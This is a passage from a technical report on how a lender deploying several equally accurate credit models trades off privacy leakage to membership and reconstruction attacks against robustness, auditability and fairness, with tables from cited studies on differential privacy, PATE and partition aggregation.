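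The paper proves that this design defends against a large family of membership attacks, but finds that new, adaptive attacks can defeat it. An attacker might, for instance, change a trivial detail so that the system no longer recognises the borrower. Models that trained on the original record would then help to answer, and the attacker could look for a difference. SELENA therefore has a second stage that trains one new model on the ensemble's answers to the training records. The operator deploys only that model.

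SELENA lowered accuracy by at most 3.9% compared with an undefended model, which could still be too much for a Rashomon set with a typical tolerance of 1–3%. Membership attacks have also improved since 2021, so SELENA may protect less well than the original tests suggested. The lender also ends up with a single model to serve. It could keep the five earlier models in reserve, but switching to one would expose a model trained directly on most of the borrowers' records.

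Diversity might also hinder copying if different models handle different applications, since the copier then has to imitate several models at once. The benefit is small when the models mostly agree. If two trees disagree on 4% of applicants and each handles half of the applications, a perfect copy of either tree reproduces about 98% of the lender's answers. To hinder a copier, the models would have to agree on real applications but disagree widely on artificial ones. This would not stop someone who can obtain realistic applications.

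### Reasons to disclose the alternatives

A secret reserve also makes it easier for a lender to abuse its choice of models. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how often someone could reverse a decision about a particular person by searching for a suitable model. They trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four datasets, varying the data processing, model type, settings and random seed. They kept the models whose Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) was at most 1% worse than that of a model chosen in good faith. The table shows the share of people for whom at least one of these models gave the opposite decision.

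| Dataset | Check on the Brier score only | Additional checks |
|---|---|---|
| FICO | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The additional checks on other measures of performance and on the difference in favourable decisions between groups made the manipulation harder but did not prevent it. The manipulator may need a different model for each person, so the figures do not mean that one model could reverse all these decisions at once. But a lender in a dispute with one applicant needs only one suitable model.

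An auditor who can only query the chosen model will not find this kind of manipulation. Even full access to the code and training data is not enough, because retraining the chosen model reproduces it exactly and gives no sign of the rejected ones. Chou and colleagues conclude that the auditor also needs a model-search plan that the developer registered in advance. None of the 54 laws, guidance documents and standards they reviewed required such a plan.

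A lender can register a plan and still keep its models secret. A plan written before training reveals nothing about individual borrowers. An auditor who already holds the training data learns nothing new about those borrowers from seeing more models, so giving that auditor confidential access to the full set adds little privacy risk. Chou and colleagues also recommend keeping dated versions of deployed models, so that a contested decision can be reviewed using the model that made it. This matters for a lender that switches models after attacks, because each switch could change the outcome of a dispute. The lender can record version numbers internally without printing them on decision letters.

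Fairness gives outsiders another reason to ask about alternatives. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that a refusal is hard to justify when an equally accurate model would have approved the applicant, and that the existence of equally accurate models puts pressure on lenders to look for the least discriminatory one. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues go further and propose a duty to search for and adopt less discriminatory models in housing, employment and credit.

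In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simple search. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the data, picked the version with the smallest gap between two groups' selection rates, and measured the gap again on new data. On the Adult dataset, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about one point for random forests, which also became slightly more useful by the researchers' measure. For logistic regression, the gap shrank by 1.7 points but usefulness fell. On the German credit data, where the gap was already small, they found no significant improvement.

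Their results are also a reason to be cautious about disclosing every rejected model. With random forests on Adult, the model that looked fairest during the search was the fairest on new data only 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this. A lender that expected punishment might search less or keep fewer records.

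Outsiders with the full set could also choose their evidence selectively. If two models looked equally fair before deployment, a plaintiff with later data could pick whichever now looks better. Laufer and colleagues show that someone with enough freedom in designing a rule can nearly always make one that outperforms the lender's model on existing data, even if it would fail on new applicants. They propose that courts ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to do better in future. Lenders pose a corresponding risk, which Ganesh and colleagues call "regulatory-washing", in which a developer searches for a model that satisfies a fairness measure without serving the measure's purpose.

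A regulator may not need the lender's own alternatives to find out whether a fairer model exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test that uses the deployed algorithm's error rates for two groups to assess whether another algorithm could be at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The test allows for regulators' limited data. It still requires data about applicants, whose privacy the regulator would have to protect, but the lender would not have to publish its reserve models.

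## Can models fail differently without revealing more?

Keeping models secret only delays the leak, because the lender exposes another model each time it switches. A lasting solution would need models that fail on different inputs but reveal the same things about past borrowers. The broker's trick would then work on only a few of them, and an outsider who had studied one model would learn little more about the borrowers from the others.

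### Two kinds of correlation

Two formulas from earlier sections show what such a set of models would look like. One is the limit that Hsu and colleagues prove for a majority vote, and the other is the amplification that Huang and colleagues derive for membership inference. For k equally strong models with a correlation of r between each pair, both formulas depend on k and r only through

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

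This value is an effective number of models. If r is 0, k models count as k, and if r is 1, they count as one. When an attack fools each model with probability p, where p is below one half, the probability that it fools the vote is at most

p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + m(½ − p)²],

and the amplification of the membership signal is m itself.

In the first formula, r is the correlation between the models' failures under attack, while in the second it is the correlation between their membership signals. By these formulas, the lender can avoid the trade-off if the correlation is low for failures and high for membership signals. Neither paper makes this comparison; this report derives it from their two results.

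Suppose the lender exposes 101 models. An attack fools each one on 20% of inputs, and a membership attack on any single model has an AUC of 0.64.

| Correlation | Effective number of models | Upper limit on how often the attack fools the vote | AUC of membership inference with all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20.2 | 8% | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 59% | 0.65 |

If both correlations are 0.04, the vote is robust but the models leak a lot. If both are 0.8, the extra models leak very little, but the guarantee for the vote is useless. The lender wants a correlation of 0.04 between failures and 0.8 between membership signals, which would give the 8% limit and an AUC of 0.65.

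This combination is possible because the failures occur on manipulated applications, whereas membership signals come from real people's records. In the earlier example, one tree tests for home ownership and the other for a savings account. If the same past borrowers have both, the trees' answers about them carry the same membership signal, but a false claim to own a home fools only the first tree. Hsu and colleagues' results on Adult and Bank suggest that such pairs exist, so a lender could look for them. However, if the trees also show how many borrowers followed each branch, the second tree may reveal something new.

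### Why a high correlation may not be enough

Highly correlated signals protect borrowers only if the models are about equally leaky. The signals are correlated partly because some borrowers are hard for every model to predict. An attacker can use one model to measure this difficulty and then remove it from another model's signal.

A model that reveals nothing about membership by itself can still make another model much more revealing. Suppose one model's signal separates members from non-members by one standard deviation, and a second model's signal does not separate them at all. Both signals have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the attacker subtracts the second signal from the first, the separation is still 1, but the variance falls to 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The two groups are now 2.2 standard deviations apart, and the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.94.

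Some membership attacks already work in a similar way. One of them, RMIA, compares a model's confidence in a record with the confidence of reference models trained without that record. Huang and colleagues tried it on their CelebA models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it identified an average of 4.4% of members from a single model, compared with 1.4% for their usual attack. When they combined three models, RMIA identified an average of 8.7% and the usual attack 4.7%.

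Their main results also suggest that the formula can underestimate the leak. If the signals from different models were independent and normally distributed, we could predict the joint AUC by converting each model's AUC into a separation between the two groups and adding the squares. For the three UTKFace models, this gives 0.88, and any positive correlation between equally strong signals should lower it. PRIME reached 0.925. It also exceeded the prediction on the other three image datasets, though by only about 0.01 on the skin images. PRIME uses several numbers from each model's answer, so a single signal per model does not capture all the information available to the attack. A lender should therefore run a joint attack on its models before relying on a high correlation between their signals.

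### Models that share a network

Building models on a shared network can make them leak similar information. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of estimating age, gender and race from the UTKFace photographs. The first used a single network to process each photograph, with a small output layer for each task. The second used a separate network for each task.

| | One shared network | Three separate networks |
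|---|---|---|
| Average error in age | 7.30 years | 7.22 years |
| Accuracy for gender | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy for race | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| AUC of membership inference from age | 0.778 | 0.789 |
| AUC from gender | 0.494 | 0.688 |
| AUC from race | 0.529 | 0.844 |
| AUC from all three | 0.799 | 0.960 |

Sharing the network reduced the joint leak considerably, but the figures do not show that it did so by making the signals more correlated. The shared network's gender and race outputs leaked almost nothing individually, so they could add little to what the age output leaked. Huang and colleagues suggest that a shared network has to learn features useful for every task, which leaves less room to memorise details specific to any one.

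But accuracy for race fell by 12.9 percentage points, far more than a Rashomon set typically allows. Conflicts between the tasks probably caused part of this loss. A lender's models all predict default, so they might lose less accuracy by sharing a network. They might also fail on the same manipulated applications, a possibility Huang and colleagues did not test.

The ten animal models that Hsu and colleagues attacked also share a network, and switching between them recovered some accuracy. The shared network was trained on another collection of images and then frozen, so training on the animal photographs did not change it. Hsu and colleagues argue that the choice of model therefore has little effect on leakage in this set, but they did not measure this effect. The argument is weak because whatever the models learned from the animal photographs must be in the components added to the network,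 and these differ from model to model. In Huang and colleagues' test, by contrast, the shared network learned from the private photographs.

In two other experiments, on the FairFace photographs and the blog posts, Huang and colleagues used models more like the animal models. They adapted copies of one pre-trained network using LoRA, which trains small additions to a network and leaves its original weights fixed. The AUCs reported earlier show that three such models together still leaked more than the leakiest one alone. These models did different tasks, so the animal models may leak less in combination, but sharing a frozen network does not prevent this extra leakage.

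### Dividing a privacy budget

Differential privacy limits the total leak no matter how the models' signals are correlated. Because privacy budgets add up, a lender that wants a total budget of 1 for ten models trained on the same records can give each only 0.1.

The effect is easiest to see for a single count, such as the number of defaults in a leaf. A standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds random noise to the count. Adding or removing one borrower changes the count by at most 1, so the average size of the noise, called its scale, has to be

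1 / budget.

A count of 50 defaults is off by about 1 on average with a privacy budget of 1, and by about 10 with a budget of 0.1.

Averaging the ten models does not make up for this. If all ten counted the same 50 defaults, the average of their answers would have about three times (√10) the error of one count that used the whole budget. Extra models are therefore worth the added error only if they differ in some useful way.

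The lender uses its budget only on models that outsiders see, provided that its choice of which model to expose does not depend on the training records. It could prepare ten private models with a budget of 0.1 each and expose them one at a time. After four switches, outsiders would have seen five models and the lender would have used 0.5. After exposing all ten, it could not expose another model trained on the same records without exceeding its limit.

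### Attacks on private networks

Huang and colleagues tested PRIME on small networks trained with DP-SGD at two noise levels.

| Training on UTKFace | Budget | AUC, best single model | AUC, three models | Accuracy for race | Average error in age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.740 | 0.879 | 76.6% | 7.5 years |
| Private, less noise | 635.2 | 0.533 | 0.550 | 72.0% | 8.7 years |
| Private, more noise | 22.7 | 0.514 | 0.519 | 67.0% | 10.2 years |

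With more noise, the attack on all three models did little better than guessing, but accuracy for race fell by 9.6 points. Less noise gave most of the same protection and reduced accuracy by half as much.

The formal guarantee accounts for almost none of this protection. A privacy budget of 22.7 allows one person's record to raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of about seven billion. The paper lists one budget for each noise level. That budget presumably applies to each model separately, so the three models together would have a budget of about 68.

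The test also favoured the defence, because Huang and colleagues trained PRIME's shadow models without privacy noise. They call the evaluation conservative because it assumes that the attacker cannot reproduce the private training. But an attacker who knows or guesses that the lender uses DP-SGD can train private shadow models, which would resemble the targets more closely. The AUC of 0.519 may therefore be too low.

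Huang and colleagues did not test whether their private models fail on different inputs. Boenisch and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer relatively well between private networks. So although DP-SGD may weaken each model's membership signal, it may also make the models more likely to fail on the same attacks, which would reduce the value of having several models.

### Attacks on private forests

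Decision trees allow a more direct test, because an attacker can try to rebuild the training table from them. In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues adapted the DRAFT attack to forests with noisy counts. The question at each node is random and does not depend on the data, so the whole privacy budget goes to the counts in the leaves. Every tree uses all the records, so the trees must share that budget. In a forest of ten trees with a total budget of 5, each tree gets 0.5, which gives a noise scale of 2.

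The attack treats the true counts as unknown. It searches among the training tables that fit the structure of all the trees for the one that requires the most probable noise. The trees all describe the same people, which helps the attacker correct errors in individual counts. The table shows the reconstruction error for 100 COMPAS records and trees with five levels of questions. Random guessing gives an error of 0.21.

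| Total budget | 1 tree | 5 trees | 10 trees | 20 trees | 30 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Ten trees sharing a privacy budget of 5 leaked much more than one tree with the same budget. Each additional tree gives the attacker more information about the borrowers, but it also leaves less budget for each tree, which means more noise. Up to about five or ten trees, the extra information outweighed the extra noise. As with the original DRAFT, part of the attack's advantage over random guessing may come only from learning how common each feature is.

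The largest forests seem to avoid the trade-off. Gorgé and colleagues report that the forests that both predicted better than a constant classifier and gave the attacker no advantage usually had either one tree or 30. They suggest that each tree in a large forest is too noisy to help the attacker, while the diversity of the trees keeps their combined prediction useful. The reported result is hard to reconcile with the statement in the paper's abstract that the only forests fully robust to the attack predicted no better than a constant classifier.

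The results in the table also cast doubt on the safety of the large forests. With 30 trees and a total budget of 5, each tree has a budget of one sixth. An attacker could ignore 20 of the trees and attack the other ten, which have a combined budget of about 1.7. The attack on ten trees with a total budget of 1 had an error of 0.16, so this attacker should do at least about as well. But the attack on all 30 trees had an error of 0.25, which is worse than random guessing. At least part of that error must come from the larger problem being harder to solve in the two hours the solver had, so a better attack would probably recover more.

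Gorgé and colleagues also describe forests that release only a noisy majority answer for each leaf, which uses less of the privacy budget than releasing all the counts. But the forest then has to take a simple vote instead of averaging probabilities, which can lower its accuracy. Auditors also often need the counts, which these forests don't release.

### Variants derived from one private release

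A lender can avoid dividing its privacy budget by making one differentially private release from the training records and deriving any number of models from it. Those models keep the release's privacy guarantee as long as deriving them does not use the private records again.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 past loans and describes each borrower by four yes-or-no features. Combining these features with the loan's outcome gives 32 groups, with about 31 loans in each on average. Each borrower belongs to only one group, so adding or removing a borrower changes only one count, and noise with a scale of 1 gives the whole table a budget of 1. The lender can then use the noisy table as training data for TreeFARMS, which lists the near-optimal trees. The total budget is still 1 whether the lender exposes one of these trees or 100,000.

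The method becomes impractical with many features. Twenty yes-or-no features and the outcome give more than two million groups, nearly all of them empty, and the noise in the empty groups would outweigh the 1,000 real loans. The models also share whatever errors the noise introduces. If the noise makes a safe group look risky, near-optimal trees that single out this group will tend to treat it as risky.

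The lender must also avoid using the original records to choose among the variants. If it tests 100 trees on its past borrowers and deploys the most accurate one, the choice depends on those borrowers' data and needs its own privacy budget. The lender can instead compare the trees using the noisy table, public data or the manipulated applications that revealed the attack. Those applications may contain private information about other people, which the privacy budget for past borrowers does not cover.

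An outsider who has the noisy table can compute the same trees and look for a trick that works on many of them. The lender can still draw its next tree at random and keep the choice secret. This secrecy affects only robustness, because the privacy guarantee holds even if the outsider knows every tree.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary model that outsiders can already inspect. The model may leak a great deal about its training records, but if the lender makes variants by pruning the exposed tree or randomly changing its weights, without using those records, the variants reveal nothing more about them. However, attackers can also make variants, as they do in the self-ensemble attacks described earlier.

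### Diversity from privacy noise

Private training also creates diversity by itself, because it has to be random and so gives a different model each time it is repeated on the same records. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) is the first analysis of this effect. It finds that private training can increase predictive multiplicity, meaning that more people receive a decision that another run of the same training would have reversed. It also derives how many times a developer has to retrain a model to estimate the effect to a chosen accuracy.

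Its theory covers logistic regression with output perturbation, a method that adds noise to the finished model's weights. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.5 above the cut-off for approval. If the noise gives this score a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of private models will reject the applicant. If the standard deviation is 1, about 31% will. This is a disadvantage for applicants because the decision depends on chance.

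The noise could help a lender under attack because it also changes the direction of the weight vector. Suppose two models start from the same weights, and each receives a noise vector as long as the original weights. If the original weights and the two noise vectors are all at right angles to one another, the cosine between the finished models is 0.5. An attack on one model then reduces the other's margins by only half as much. But noise this large could make both models too inaccurate for the Rashomon set.

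The lender can get this diversity in two ways, and only one of them weakens privacy further. If it returns to the original weights and adds fresh noise for every new model, an outsider can average the models to cancel much of the noise. Averaging ten models leaves about a third of the error in one, so each model needs its own share of the privacy budget. If the lender instead adds more noise to a private model it has already released, averaging the variants only recovers that model, and the privacy budget does not increase.

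### Models trained on different borrowers

The lender can also train each model on different people. Suppose it divides 5,000 past loans into 50 parts of 100 and trains one model on each part. If it sets the division in advance, changing one borrower's record affects only one model and can change at most one vote. PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) uses this property to protect privacy, and Deep Partition Aggregation uses it to resist false training records.

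For a yes-or-no decision, a simple version of PATE adds noise to the number of models that predict default and checks whether the result is above half. One borrower can change this number by at most 1, so a privacy budget of 0.5 requires a noise scale of 2. If 34 of the 50 models predict default, the noise reverses the decision 0.6% of the time, but if the vote is 26 to 24, it reverses the decision 30% of the time.

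Each noisy vote uses some of the budget, so the lender cannot answer every applicant this way. At 0.5 per decision, 1,000 applicants would use up a budget of 500 by simple addition. PATE therefore takes votes on a limited number of unlabelled records and trains a new model, called the student, on the answers. These records should come from people whose data does not need the same protection. The lender deploys only the student, which can serve any number of applicants without using more of the budget.

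The answers can also train more than one student. A lender could compute a Rashomon set from the same privately labelled records, and exposing every model in the set would cause no more privacy loss than exposing one. This combines PATE with the derived variants described above. The students may be less accurate than models trained directly on the loans, because they learn from noisy answers and fewer records.

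PATE's more detailed analysis assigns a smaller privacy loss to votes on which nearly all the models agree, because one borrower's data is then very unlikely to change the outcome. Disagreement among the voting models therefore increases the privacy loss, but the students can disagree with one another without adding to it.

Deep Partition Aggregation leaves out the noise and calculates how many false records a decision can withstand. It assigns each record to a part by a fixed rule based only on the record's contents, so inserting or deleting a record affects only one part and changes at most one model's vote. Suppose the vote is 34 to 16 for default. An attacker who inserts eight false records can change at most eight votes, which leaves a majority of 26 to 24. A ninth could produce a tie, so the decision is then guaranteed to hold only if ties go to the original answer. Altering an existing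 record can move it to another part and affect two models, so it counts as two changes.

This certificate does not provide differential privacy. If the vote is 26 to 24, one borrower's record may determine whether the result is a majority or a tie, and an attacker who knows all the other records could detect the difference. PATE adds noise to the vote counts, so the attacker could not be certain.

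Both methods lose accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. A leaf that contains a fifth of the borrowers has 1,000 loans in the full dataset but only 20 in one of the 50 parts. If the true default rate in this leaf is 20%, the measured rate is typically off by about one percentage point in the full dataset and nine in a single part. Voting cancels some of these errors, but it cannot recover a pattern that is too rare to show up in 100 loans. Using more parts reduces each borrower's influence on the vote but makes every model less accurate. Many of the 50 models may therefore be too inaccurate, compared with the best model for the full dataset, to belong to the Rashomon set.

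Training private trees on separate data does not reduce their relative noise either. Since no borrower appears in two parts of the data, each of ten trees can use the whole budget of 1, and the noise scale is 1 instead of 10. But a leaf that would hold 50 borrowers if the tree used all the data now holds about five, so the noise is about 20% of the count in both cases. Gorgé and colleagues also point out that noise distorts smaller counts proportionally more.

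They also explain that when the trees are trained on separate data, no borrower appears in two of them. An attacker trying to reconstruct the data therefore gains nothing by matching rows across trees, as DRAFT does, and can only attack each tree on its own.

Membership inference may become easier if outsiders can query every model. Only one of the 50 models was trained on a particular borrower's record, so an attacker can use the other 49 as reference models, like those used by RMIA, to see how confident a model is without that record. The lender should therefore keep the individual models hidden and release only noisy votes or a student model trained on those votes.

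Neither method guarantees anything against altered applications. A false training record can affect only one model, but an applicant who closes a credit card changes the input to all 50. The models were trained on records of similar people and may all rely on the number of open cards. One changed feature in the application could therefore reverse a unanimous vote that can withstand 24 false training records.
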